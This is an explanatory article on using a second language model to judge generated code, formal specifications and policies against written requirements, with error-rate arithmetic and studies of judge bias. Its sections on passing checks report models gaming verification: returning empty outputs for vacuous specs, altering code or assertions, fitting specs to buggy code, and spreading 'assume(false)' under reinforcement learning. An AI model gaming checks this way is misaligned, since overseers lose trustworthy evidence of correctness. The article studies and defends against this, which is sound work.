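# Using a second language model to check generated code and policies against the original intent: how reliable the judge is and how its errors compound

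## What does it mean for one model to check another's work against the original intent?

One large language model can turn a plain-English description into a program, and a second can read both and give an opinion on whether they match. The first model is the generator, its output is the artifact, and the second model is the judge. Organisations use this arrangement for ordinary code, for formal specifications (precise, machine-checkable statements of what a program must guarantee) and for executable policies (written rules turned into code that allows or denies actions). Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called the technique "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, where they used strong models instead of human raters to grade chat assistants' answers.

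The original intent is what a person or organisation wanted. The judge model receives only the generated code or policy and a written requirement, which is somebody's attempt to record that intent. The value of a favourable verdict therefore depends partly on how much of the intent the requirement leaves out.

### From intent to verdict

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a simple example. A user wants to remove every number that occurs more than once in a list, so that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 3, 4]. The user writes, "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." That sentence could equally mean keeping one copy of each number, which would give [1, 2, 3, 4]. The written requirement therefore loses the distinction between the two before anyone has written any code.

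Requirements in industry can be contradictory or incomplete. Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026), in *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, describe a system at the carmaker NIO that checks in-vehicle WiFi software. They analyzed 222 requirement items and found 75 issues. One password rule required uppercase letters, lowercase letters, digits and special characters, but included an example pattern that broke the rule, and nobody had noticed for more than a year. Another item required the WiFi hotspot to switch off when the system was "not in use" but did not define that state.

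Next the generator turns the requirement into an artifact. For "remove duplicates", Lahiri shows a typical model response, a one-line function that keeps the first copy of each number. A human programmer might have asked which meaning the user intended, but the model picks one based on patterns in its training data. A generator can also lose meaning by dropping a condition or writing an ordinary bug. Some organisations add an intermediate step. At NIO, one agent, ruleMiner, extracts checkable rules from the requirements document, and another, codeAuditor, compares the source code with those rules. The rules give people something short to inspect, but extracting them can also lose meaning. Even at temperature 0, the setting that should make a model's output most repeatable, ruleMiner could produce different rules from the same document, so the team merged the results of up to three runs. Manual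 inspection of the WiFi rules found none that were wrong, but the team did not measure how many rules were missing.

When a request is ambiguous, a judge can reasonably approve a program the user didn't want. For example, a function that keeps one copy of each number fits one natural reading of "remove duplicates", but it is the wrong program if the user wanted every repeated number removed entirely. A judge can also misread a clear requirement, either by overlooking a fault or by enforcing a condition that nobody wrote.

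Finally, a person or another program acts on the judgement. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, point to automated pipelines in which a model's judgement triggers or blocks later steps, such as merging a change. Most such steps can use only a yes or a no. If the judge's explanation mentioned that "duplicates" has two meanings, that remark has no effect unless a person reads it before the merge.

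### Verification and validation

Software engineers had names for part of this problem long before language models. Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, distinguished verification from validation. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives his distinction as two questions, "am I building the product right?" for verification and "am I building the right product?" for validation. Pezze and Young's textbook describes verification as checking that descriptions at neighbouring levels of detail, down to the code, are consistent, and validation as looking for discrepancies between those descriptions and what people actually need.

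A test verifies a program on a finite number of inputs. Someone runs the program on [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] and compares the output with an expected value, but a pass doesn't show that the program handles other inputs correctly. In a proof, a program called a verifier establishes that the code meets its formal specification for all possible inputs. Neither method by itself validates that the code does what the user intended. If the formal specification for the example says "keep one copy of each number", the proof can succeed even though the user wanted something else. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applies Boehm's distinction between verification and validation to this case, in which the verifier checks code only against the specification and has no access to the natural-language requirement.

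A judge fits less neatly into this scheme. When it compares code with a written requirement, it is doing informal verification, without the guarantee of a proof. When it compares a formal specification with the requirement behind it, it checks a step that a proof assumes is correct. This is only part of validation, because the comparison ends at the requirement's wording. If the wording doesn't capture the intent, as in "remove duplicates", even a flawless judge would find nothing wrong, except perhaps the ambiguity itself.

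Full validation therefore depends on the person who wanted the software. Lahiri says the user is the only oracle for a specification's correctness, meaning the only source that can settle whether it is right. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers read short functions, each with a model-written assertion about its output, and judged whether the assertion described the function correctly. They were right on 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and reported about the same confidence for both, roughly 4 out of 5. Plain-English explanations brought no overall benefit. Low-quality explanations led to worse judgements than accurate ones did, and left people more confident than no explanation at all. The participants were assessing somebody else's functions,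 so the experiment does not measure how well people recognise their own intent, but it does suggest that asking a person to approve a formal statement is a weak form of validation.

Concrete examples may work better. TiCoder, a tool Lahiri describes, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs produce different outputs and has the user choose the right one. For the list above, a user who rejects [1, 2, 3, 4] settles the meaning with one answer. In one study, 15 professional developers evaluated generated code correctly 40% of the time without the tool and 84% with it. The study was small and used benchmark problems, and its task differed from Kaufman and Murali's, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

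### How a judge receives the question

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three forms of judging, which can be combined. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one output. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two outputs or marks them as tied. Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the prompt for the judge to compare against.

In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ten candidates make 45 pairs. Scoring each answer separately avoids this, but the scores can miss subtle differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise preferences when someone changes the judge model. Pairwise comparison has a more basic drawback for checking code against a requirement, because it can pick the better of two programs without showing whether either one meets the requirement. Where a trusted reference program exists, developers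 can often run both programs on the same inputs and compare the results, which leaves less for a judge to decide. The judge's common task is therefore to answer a yes-or-no question about a single artifact without a reference.

The prompt for such a question is usually short. The fullest of the three that Jin and Chen tested assigns the model the role of a senior software engineer who specialises in code review, then gives the requirement and the code. The model must first answer YES or NO to whether the code satisfies the requirement, ignoring indentation errors and missing type hints. If the answer is NO, it must explain why, citing particular lines or conditions, and then supply a corrected version. A program reads the first word and records the verdict. Amster and colleagues used a baseline prompt containing only the requirement, the formal artifact with its context, and a field that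 accepts YES or NO, without a role, worked examples or a request for reasoning.

Small choices in the grading prompt matter, such as whether the model explains its verdict before or after giving it. Zheng and colleagues tell the model to "act as an impartial judge" and to write a short explanation before the score. Jin and Chen tell it to give the verdict first. Because a language model writes its text in order, an explanation written first can influence the score, while one written afterward can only justify an answer already given, unless the model has reasoned at length beforehand.

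### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can be wrong in two directions. A false acceptance is the approval of an artifact that does not meet its requirement. A false rejection is the rejection of one that does. To count them, someone needs a set of artifacts whose right answers are already known from elsewhere, for instance from running tests. Suppose there are 200 of them, half correct and half faulty, and the judge's verdicts come out like this (the numbers are invented):

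| | Judge approves | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifact meets the requirement | 80 | 20 (false rejections) | 100 |
| Artifact does not meet it | 10 (false acceptances) | 90 | 100 |

The judge rejects 20 of the 100 correct artifacts, a false rejection rate of 20%, and accepts 10 of the 100 faulty ones, a false acceptance rate of 10%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the judge's accuracy on the two rows, here (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85%. Amster and colleagues report it as macro recall. It is more informative than plain accuracy when the rows have different totals. On a set with 950 correct artifacts and 50 faulty ones, a judge that approves everything has a plain accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as chance. Calculated the same way, the balanced accuracy of the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment is about 61.5%.

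Papers differ in how they use "false positive" and "false negative". Jin and Chen treat "the code is correct" as the positive answer, so a false rejection is a false negative in their tables and a false acceptance is a false positive. Work on bug detection often treats "there is a bug" as the positive answer, which swaps the two terms.

All of these rates assume that the written requirement matches the user's intent. The function that keeps one copy of each number would normally go in the top row of the table, and approving it would count as a success. A benchmark can measure only what is lost between the requirement and the verdict, unless its builders went back to the users to check whether the requirement captured what they wanted.

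There is a second reason why a team cannot tell from a judge's error rates how far to trust its approvals. The share of faulty artifacts among those approved also depends on how many were faulty before review. Suppose the judge from the table reviews 1,000 new artifacts, of which 500 are faulty. It approves 400 of the correct ones and 50 of the faulty ones, so 50 of the 450 approved artifacts are faulty, about 11%. If a better generator produces only 100 faulty artifacts in 1,000, the judge, with the same error rates, approves 720 correct ones and 10 faulty ones, and the faulty share falls to 1.4%. If a poor generator produces 900 faulty artifacts, the judge approves 80 correct ones and 90 faulty ones, so more than half of the approved artifacts are faulty.

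In general, if f is the share of faulty artifacts before review, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, then the faulty share among approved artifacts is

f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × (1 − r)).

Rejections show the opposite pattern. In the batch with 100 faulty artifacts, the judge rejects 90 of them and 180 correct ones, so two out of three rejections are mistaken. A team with a good generator will mostly see false alarms from its judge, and may be tempted to loosen or ignore it.

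Benchmarks fix f by design. Jin and Chen pair every task with one correct and one buggy program, so f is 50%, but it may differ in the code a company generates. The calculation also assumes that a and r stay the same as f changes. This is probably too optimistic, because the faults that remain after a generator improves are likely to be less obvious, and a judge may miss more of them.

### Why the practice spread

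*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) argues that code review worked largely because a senior engineer could read a change faster than a junior one could write it, which let review keep pace without anyone planning for it. Coding agents, models that write and test whole features with little supervision, now write code faster than engineers can read it. A second model reads as fast as the first one writes, costs far less than an engineer's time, and explains its verdict. Zheng and colleagues (2023) also claimed scalability and explainability as the two benefits of model judges.

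*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 24 November 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. In the survey, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, but the figure doesn't show whether a separate model does the reviewing or the same one gets a second prompt. Half reported that pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The last figure warrants some caution because CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review.

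So far, model review has mostly supplemented human review rather than replacing it. In the survey, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it, though 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail. Asked who is accountable for a change that one agent writes, another reviews and an automated system merges, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% the person who approved it.

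The survey also shows that organisations are better set up to notice the judge's false rejections than its false acceptances. When an AI review tool reports a problem, about 74% of respondents say that a person always or usually checks it, which catches false rejections. A false acceptance raises no flag and shows up mainly as a defect in production, and only 22% of respondents said their organisations track those defects.

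## How can generated code or rules pass every check and still miss the intent?

Some false acceptances happen even though every automatic check worked as designed. The tests pass and the verifier accepts the proof, but the specification behind them requires less than, or something different from, what the user wanted.

Amster and colleagues illustrate this with a request to sort a list. The formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no items out of order, and a verifier can prove that it does so for every input. To rule this program out and capture the intent, the specification must also require that each item occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. If it requires only that every item in the input appear in the output and vice versa,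 a program can turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] and still pass.

Models do find gaps between a specification and its intent. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and had them write code with a proof that it met the specification. One specification was meant to make the program sort a list and remove duplicates. Its main condition was that a number is in the output exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the output. An empty output satisfies this condition because both sides of "exactly when" are false for every number. A model returned the empty list, and the proof checker accepted the proof. The same file contained a commented-out test with the expected output, [0, 2, 3, 5, 9, 123], which would have exposed the problem.

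### A refund limit with a loophole

The same thing can happen to a written policy. Suppose a company allows at most $500 in refunds per order without a manager's approval, and a model translates the policy like this:

```
# faulty: limits each refund
allow refund(order, amount) if
    amount <= 500
    or manager_approved
```

An employee can now refund $300 twice on the same order. Each request is under the limit, so both pass, and the customer receives $600 without a manager's approval. This is a loophole, a case that the artifact permits and the intent forbids. The corrected rule limits the order's total:

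```
# corrected: limits the total for the order
allow refund(order, amount) if
    already_refunded(order) + amount <= 500
    or manager_approved
```

The first $300 still passes. The second brings the total to $600, so it needs a manager.

Ordinary checks can easily miss the difference, because the two rules give different results only when an order has more than one refund. Tests with refunds of $499, $500 and $501 give the same results under both rules if each test starts with a new order. A verifier can prove that the faulty rule never allows a single refund above $500 without approval, but that isn't what the policy requires. A reviewer who compares the rule with the sentence will find the right number, the right comparison and the exception for managers.

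The corrected rule also needs the running total for the order, which the faulty rule does not. If the software that evaluates the rule receives only the current request, no rule written for it can enforce this policy. The system also has to update the total in the same step as the decision. Otherwise, it could check two requests that arrive together against a total of zero and approve both.

### Ways a translation goes wrong

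A formal specification usually consists of preconditions, which define the inputs a program must handle, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the result. Mistakes in the two parts have different effects.

One common mistake is to omit a condition. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well models turn programming problems into formal specifications, includes a problem that promises that at least n − 1 of n rectangles share a common point. Two models left this promise out of the preconditions. Without it, nobody can prove that a correct program's output is right, so the omission would show up later as a failed proof. An omission from the postconditions makes the proof easier, so it wouldn't show up this way. A missing prohibition in a policy can also go unnoticed. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) counts missing deny rules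 and incomplete conditions among the security-critical errors in model-written access rules. If a policy lets staff open project files but excludes contractors, and the translation drops the exclusion, everyone who should have access still has it, so nobody has a reason to complain.

A condition can also be present but too weak. Another problem in *Verus-SpecGym* calls for pairs of numbers with no common divisor greater than 1. One model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even, which allows (3, 6), even though both are divisible by 3. In the benchmark of Bursuc and colleagues, a specification for convolution, a standard way of combining two lists of numbers, fixes only the length of the result, so any list of that length satisfies it. Running the program on concrete cases can expose such gaps. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*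 (2026) describes a case where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that wrongly allowed results below −1. The verifier accepted the program, but the tests failed.

At the extreme, a specification is vacuous, meaning it rules out nothing. Any program meets a specification whose postcondition is "true", because every result satisfies it, or whose precondition is "false", because no input does. A specification can also be too strong, but then it rejects correct programs, and somebody is likely to notice.

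Sometimes a model adds something that nobody asked for. An access rule might check an employee's "clearance level" when the company's records have no such field, so its effect depends on how the software treats a missing value. *Structured Decomposition* tries to prevent this by restricting the generator to attributes the organisation has defined. Bursuc and colleagues found a similar problem when a model translated a specification from Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The original described what counts as a valid input grid but left some helper functions undefined. The model filled the gaps with placeholders. In its translation, the function that splits text into lines always returns the word "dummy", and the function that checks whether an input is valid always returns true.

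The refund rule has the right limit but the wrong scope, since it applies to each refund instead of each order. A specification can also cover the wrong inputs. *Spec-Harness* (2026) describes a method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The specification a model wrote for it excludes valid inputs such as "+" and "~". It requires only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter, and it requires nothing for the other characters it accepts. A method that returned "Q" for every input would satisfy this specification. Fixing it takes a weaker precondition, to accept the excluded inputs, and a stronger postcondition, to require the correct output.

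A model may also resolve an ambiguity without flagging it, as in the "remove duplicates" request. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that code models generated code without asking for clarification in over 63% of ambiguous cases. Asking a model beforehand whether a requirement is ambiguous helps only somewhat. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), about half of the requirements that models flagged as ambiguous were clear, and the models had trouble locating or resolving real ambiguities.

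Defaults in policy languages can also silently settle a question. In Cedar, a language for access rules, a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it. If a document contains both "managers may open all reports" and "nobody may open draft reports", the translated rules will run without error and keep managers out of drafts, whether or not the company wanted that. When what a policy must allow conflicts with what it must deny, *AutoCedar* (2026), a system for writing Cedar policies, sends the conflict back for review.

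Finally, a model can fit the specification to faulty code. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but it starts with 0 as its best candidate. For [−5, −2] it returns 0 instead of −2. A model that reads this program while writing the specification may require the result to be "the largest number in the list, or 0 if all are negative". The proof then succeeds because the specification allows the bug.

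### How often it happens

There is no general rate for these errors, because studies count different things in different settings. Some figures don't measure frequency. For instance, all 182 faulty Dafny examples used by Amster and colleagues pass verification because the benchmark they came from required it.

Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of successful outputs by hand, five for each combination of language and data source, or at most 125 in total. About 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations, so in nearly a quarter of the cases the model had proved its program correct for a task other than the intended one. Many of the weak Verus specifications came from translation by a model, while some of the weak Lean ones came from the original sources, so people had made such mistakes too. The team had already used a model judge to compare translations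 with their sources, and it had evidently missed the poor translations that remained. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and draws equally from large and small sources.

*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 903 faulty C programs that people had written for programming contests. The models received each program and its problem statement, without being told that the program was faulty, and wrote a formal specification for it. The verifier Frama-C then checked the program against the specification. A faithful specification should make this check fail, since the program does not do what the problem requires.

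When the check passed, the team classified the specification as weak or misled. A weak specification is too loose to expose the bug, and a misled one follows the faulty program's behaviour instead of the requirement.

| Model | Misled | Weak | Share of the 903 faulty programs verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48 | 35 | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 6 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 36 | 33 | 7.6% |

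Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models. The sorting was automatic, based on running contest tests while checking the specification's conditions, and it agreed only moderately with human analysis. But people who examined 150 of the specifications also classified more as misled (48) than as weak (27).

The low percentages in the last column are less reassuring than they look, because even for correct programs, only 15% to 25% of the specifications led to a successful proof. Programs without branches or loops are easier to prove. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, the verifier proved 60% of the correct programs of this kind and 40% of the faulty ones, so a successful proof was weak evidence that the program was right. GPT-5.5 did much better, at 65% and 13%. All three models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may have worsened their results.

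A generator can also pass a check by changing the problem it was given. *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on C programs containing assertions, which are conditions that must hold at a given point in the program. The models had to add the specifications the verifier needed to prove the assertions. Some outputs altered the code or the assertions and still passed. Measured accuracy fell by about 20% on average when these cases were no longer counted as successes. The share of outputs with such changes ranged from 9% to 73%, depending on the model and the set of programs.

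Not all of these changes were harmful. In one case a model replaced a global variable with a fixed constant, which did not affect the result. In another, the original assertion required every element of an array to be zero, and the model's version also allowed the value 1 at very high positions. The array was too short to reach those positions, so the two assertions were equivalent. The 20% is therefore the share of apparent successes that depended on changing the task, and the share in which the change altered the task's meaning is probably smaller. Changing the task this way is also the easiest kind of error to catch, because an ordinary program can compare the returned code and assertions with the originals, as Xu and colleagues did, without a model judging what they mean.

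### When passing the check becomes the goal

Even if nobody trains the model, a pipeline that keeps whatever passes verification will favour weak specifications, because they are easier to satisfy. In an invented example, a model writes 100 specifications, 20 of which are too weak, and then tries to write a verified program for each. It might succeed on 18 of the 20 weak specifications but only 24 of the 80 faithful ones. Weak specifications would then make up 18 of the 42 verified results, or 43%, up from 20% of the original set. The figures from Bursuc and colleagues cover only successful outputs, so they may partly reflect this selection.

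Repeated repair can add to the problem. Wang and colleagues let models revise their specifications up to three times, using feedback from the verifier and a model judge. On faulty programs, the number of faithful specifications from GPT-5.5 peaked after the first revision and then declined. If the code is wrong, a failed proof may be the right outcome, but a model that treats it as an error to fix may change the specification until the faulty code passes.

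Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, makes this pressure stronger. *Re:Form* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded when its specifications were consistent with the given code and began to produce weak specifications that passed trivially. *SpecRL* (2026) explains that a vacuous specification that verifies can receive a higher reward than a meaningful one that fails, so training pushes the model toward the vacuous one, and the model may need many further updates to recover.

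Even when the specification is set in advance, flaws in it can reward a model for code that misses the intent. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a model earned the full reward without writing the intended algorithm. Some specifications were too weak to define the desired behaviour. Others came with a helper function that already computed the answer, which the model called.

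A model can pick up the same habit from examples in its prompt. *AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) describes a system that translates Dafny programs into Verus and adds successful translations to a pool of examples for later attempts, so one bad translation can influence many others. The researchers tested the system on 100 programs with its safeguards removed. At first, only one translation contained "assume(false)", a debugging statement that makes the verifier accept any program, but the trick soon spread to all the translations. When the researchers blocked it, the model found others, such as trivial specifications and rarely used statements that permit infinite loops.

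The full system has three safeguards. A list of fixed rules catches known tricks like "assume(false)", and a model compares each translation with the original program. The third safeguard, called the exploit model, receives only the new specification and writes 32 very simple programs meant to cheat it, such as one that returns an empty array. If any of them passes the verifier, the system treats the specification as too weak and discards the translation. This would probably catch the faulty sorting specification, since returning an empty list is one of the first things to try. The exploit model doesn't have to recognise a weak specification by reading it, because the verifier decides whether the programs pass.

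Other training methods guard against the problem in simpler ways. *SpecRL* gives no reward for vacuous conditions or for changes to the original program. *Re:Form* rewards specifications that are at least as precise as a trusted one, so it works only where a trusted one already exists. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) runs an integrity audit before the verifier and rejects any output that changes the specification or assumes what it was supposed to prove. Even with this audit, the share of verified solutions on DafnyBench, a set of Dafny programs, rose from 66.1% to 93.5% during training. However, the audit keeps the specification as written, so any condition that its writer forgot stays missing.

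Searching for trivial programs has a similar limit, because it finds only specifications that are too loose. Amster and colleagues give an example of a specification that is precise but wrong. The program is supposed to remove the first element of an array, but the specification requires the result to be everything except the last element. A program that always returns an empty array fails this specification, as does any other shortcut, because the specification allows only one output for each input. AlphaVerus would have to rely on its comparison model, which is a language model, to notice that the specification removes the wrong element.

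## What did MT-Bench and later studies show about the reliability and biases of model judges?

The judge's reliability matters a great deal when only a judge can catch a wrong specification. Zheng and colleagues made the first systematic study of model judges, using chat assistants' answers rather than code. Much of the later research on judges' biases builds on their tests.

### MT-Bench

MT-Bench has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories that include writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Every question has a follow-up. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. Six models answered the questions, ranging from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained as an assistant. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4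 judged the same answers by pairwise comparison and by single-answer grading, in which it scored each answer separately and the higher score won.

Agreement here means the chance that two randomly chosen judges of the given kinds reach the same verdict on a random question. These are the figures for the first question of each conversation:

| Who is compared | Ties included | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
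| GPT-4 (pairwise) and an expert | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 (single-answer) and an expert | 60% | 85% |
| Two experts | 63% | 81% |
| An expert and the experts' majority vote | 81% | 90% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 50% |

The study's headline result, that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time and as often as people agree with each other, comes from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. Ties include every comparison in which GPT-4 or the expert saw no winner. Zheng and colleagues also counted a comparison as a tie if GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers were swapped. Excluding ties left 859 of 1,343 comparisons for pairwise GPT-4, so the 85% figure omits more than a third of them, probably the harder ones. With ties included, GPT-4 and an expert disagreed about a third of the time.

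GPT-4 also seems to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, partly because of how agreement is counted. If three experts vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of experts agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three experts. A judge that always sided with the majority would therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues treat an expert's agreement with the majority as the upper bound, and GPT-4 falls short of it in both columns.

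Agreement also depends on which models are compared. It was about 70% when the two models were close in quality and nearly 100% when one was far better, so including weak models in a benchmark makes a judge look more reliable.

When an expert's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the expert GPT-4's explanation. The experts called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanations may have included points the experts had missed, or they may simply have been persuasive. Most MT-Bench questions have no right answer that could distinguish these possibilities.

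### Grading mathematics

GPT-4 graded mathematics answers badly, even though the questions had right answers. Zheng and colleagues had it compare two weak models' answers to ten questions, showing it each pair in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgements, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct.

In one example, a shopper buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. One assistant answered $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 worked out the correct subtotals of $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and judged that answer correct. It gave the right total, $280, when it received the question alone, so the wrong answer in its prompt had affected its calculation.

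Telling GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading cut the failures from 14 to 6, but it still often repeated the mistake in the answer it was grading. The researchers then had GPT-4 solve each problem in a separate prompt, without seeing the candidates, and added that solution to the grading prompt as a reference, which cut the failures to 3. The sample is tiny, and because the judge wrote its own reference, the method can help only with problems the judge can solve. Still, the result suggests a judge should work out what the code must do before seeing it. A similar cause may explain why some specifications in Wang and colleagues' study followed the faulty program instead of the problem statement.

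### From preference to correctness

A judge's agreement with people is evidence of its reliability only where people can recognise a good answer. Agreement is mostly a good measure for a blog post, because what people prefer is close to what the writer wants to know. For a proof or a program, a rater in a hurry may choose the worse answer because it looks more plausible or is longer, and a judge that makes the same mistake gets a higher agreement score.

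Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from questions with checkable answers. They had GPT-4o answer hard questions several times each and kept those it got right only some of the time. Each test item pairs a right answer with a wrong one, both written by GPT-4o, so differences in style give the judge little help in choosing between them. The benchmark has 350 pairs, 42 of them on coding. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as wrong.

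GPT-4o, a successor to the model that had matched the experts, scored 51% with a simple prompt and 57% with one that told it to write its own answer first. A judge that guessed at random but kept its choice when the two answers were swapped would score 50%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. Models that reason at length before answering did much better. The best, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, reached 81%.

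Overall, a model's accuracy as a judge was close to its accuracy at solving the same problems, but in coding the models were worse at judging than at solving. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the coding problems and judged 64% of the pairs correctly, and GPT-4o solved 74% and judged 60%. All four models that Tan and colleagues compared showed this gap, though its exact size is uncertain because there were only 42 coding pairs. In mathematics, judging was easier than solving.

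*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on both benchmarks in March and April 2026. The table shows seven of them. Position bias is how far the share of wins for the answer shown first is from 0.5, so 0 means no bias and 0.5 is the maximum.

| Judge | Agreement with people on MT-Bench (ties dropped) | Correct on JudgeBench | Position bias on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
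| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 0.057 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 0.192 |

The judges perform almost equally well on MT-Bench, and none does clearly better than GPT-4 did in 2023. On JudgeBench, the best judge scores more than 30 percentage points higher than the worst. An organisation that chose Llama 3.3 70B for its good MT-Bench result would get one of the weakest judges of correctness in the study.

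Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's κ, which corrects agreement for chance. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance, then κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They found that the judges' κ on MT-Bench ranged from 0.38 to 0.51, and they conclude that raw agreement overstates a judge's ability by 34 to 41 percentage points. Correcting for chance can't explain a gap that large. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about a third, 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78. A κ of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, almost exactly what Zheng and colleagues found with ties included. The gap is probably so large because κ was calculated with ties included and the raw percentage without them.

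The JudgeBench results in the table also use more lenient scoring than the original ones, because they rest on one judgement per pair instead of two. GPT-4o scores 67% in the table, compared with at most 57% in Tan and colleagues' results. But Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have lowered some scores. High scores no longer require the largest models. *JudgeProfile* (2026) lists two JudgeBench scores per model, and both are at least 87% for Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, and below 72% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

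A judge that scores 96% on JudgeBench may miss more than 4% of the faults in new code. Each JudgeBench pair contains one right answer and one wrong one, and choosing between them is easier than deciding whether a single program is correct. The wrong answers are also GPT-4o's mistakes from 2024. When Tan and colleagues built a second set of pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, that model's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%, and other judges also did worse. A stronger generator's mistakes are harder to spot, so reviewing a 2026 model's code is harder than judging the pairs in JudgeBench.

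### Order and length

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed the judges each pair of very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test is deliberately hard, because even a person might not be able to choose between such answers. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 99% of the time.

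The standard remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the two answers, and to count a win only if both verdicts agree. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but made each call four times as expensive and did not improve its agreement with people.

Position bias has almost disappeared in some newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, but it doesn't shrink reliably with each generation. GPT-5.4 has more of it than GPT-4o. It also tends to be worse on hard questions. Norman and colleagues measured it in 16 judges and found that the median share of verdicts that flipped with the order of the answers was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

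Repeating the same prompt does not reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability in the study, 0.992 out of 1, and also the strongest position bias, because it kept favouring the same position. For code review, this bias matters mainly when a judge picks the best of several candidate programs, since a yes-or-no question about one program involves no ordering of candidates.

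Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their quality. Zheng and colleagues tested it by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list, which made each answer longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 9%.

Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. This suggests that verbosity bias has shrunk, although they used a single grading prompt and warn against generalising from it. Unlike the test with padded lists, their measure also doesn't hold quality constant, so the two results are hard to compare.

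### Preference for a judge's own writing

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor its own answers. The researchers drew no conclusion about whether models prefer their own answers, because they had little data and couldn't easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

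Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, studied self-preference more closely, using summaries of news articles. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 each compared their own summaries with those written by the other models and by people. For each pair of models, the judges' average confidence in their own summaries added up to more than 100%. Two judges comparing the same two summaries can't both be right if each prefers its own, so this shows some self-preference even without human ratings.

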